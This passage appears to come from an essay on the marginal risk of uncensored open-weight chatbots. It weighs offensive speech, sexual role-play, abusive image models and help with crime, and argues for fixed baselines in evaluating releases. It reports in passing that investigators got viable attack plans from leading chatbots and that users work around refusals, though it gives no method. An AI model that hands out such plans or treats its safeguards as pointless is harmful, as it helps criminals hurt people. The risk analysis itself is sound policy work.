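In a made-up example, 1,000 people attempt a crime and 100 (10%) succeed. If a chatbot's advice raises the success rate to 11%, 10 more succeed. If its encouragement also persuades 100 more people to try, 121 succeed (11% of 1,100), which is 21 more than without the chatbot. Tests of whether a model gives accurate instructions measure only its effect on the success rate, so they would miss 11 of those 21 additional crimes.

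Developers already use this kind of reasoning. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a maliciously trained version with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

The method is weak when it compares each new model only with the last one, because small increases in risk compound. Twenty releases that each add 5% will multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 without any of them looking reckless. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with search engines and books, avoids this. It also makes sense to judge each use of a chatbot separately.

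#### Offensive speech

An uncensored chatbot adds almost no risk for someone who uses it to read crude jokes at home. Insults are already plentiful online, mainstream chatbots will swear if asked, and uncensored models produce hateful text less readily than one might expect.

Chatbots also let one person post such text in bulk and look like a crowd, as Kilcher did with his bots on /pol/. But the harm happens on a website whose owner can limit how fast an account posts, require bots to identify themselves and remove abuse. Those measures work whether the text came from a person or from any model. Taking a rude model off Hugging Face would inconvenience comedians and novelists, and harassers would still have plenty of other ways to write insults.

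#### Sexual role-play

Adults can already find erotic fiction on almost any theme. A chatbot adds a partner that replies at once, remembers the user's tastes and can continue for as long as the user wants. Many people want that, and for most of them it is probably harmless. OpenAI's advisers worried about unhealthy attachment, but users can also become attached to chatbots that are filtered and not sexual.

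The added risk is larger for children, because a companion chatbot can draw a child into a sexual conversation, which a story can't do. Age checks and rules for deployers, such as those in California, address this risk without stopping adults from using the same model. They don't help when a child runs a model on a home computer, where parents have more influence than regulators.

Images deserve stricter treatment than text. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Some of these images show real children, and even those that don't can waste the time of police trying to identify victims. So the added harm is documented, and limits could target a narrow class of models. UpGuard's small sample also contained sexual text about invented children, but researchers don't know whether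 chatbots that produce it lead users towards real abuse, away from it or neither. Several countries prohibit such text regardless, and a deployer has no good reason to permit it.

#### Help with crime

GAO's investigators got viable attack plans from all four leading chatbots, so an uncensored model isn't necessary to get such a plan. It mainly makes the process easier. A person using a downloaded model doesn't have to spend hours getting around refusals and suspensions, and no company has a chance to notice a pattern and call the police.

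The extra risk depends on the crime. Writing the email was never the hardest part of a scam, since criminals already had templates, and spam filters and banks' fraud checks still work when an AI writes the message. A model probably helps scammers most by letting them write more messages, and in languages they don't speak. It can also replace some of the skill needed to write malware, though downloadable models trail the best proprietary ones by several months. Very few people would try to make biological weapons, but the possible harm is so great that even a small increase in their chance of success could outweigh every benefit of an unrestricted answer.

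That is the best argument for stopping a release, or for leaving whole fields of hazardous science out of the pretraining data. It doesn't apply to the pirate's jokes, which don't require that knowledge.

The marginal risk of uncensored models can also rise even if the models do not change. If OpenAI and Anthropic make their chatbots much harder to misuse, people with criminal plans will get less help from them, and an old uncensored model saved on a laptop will be more useful by comparison.
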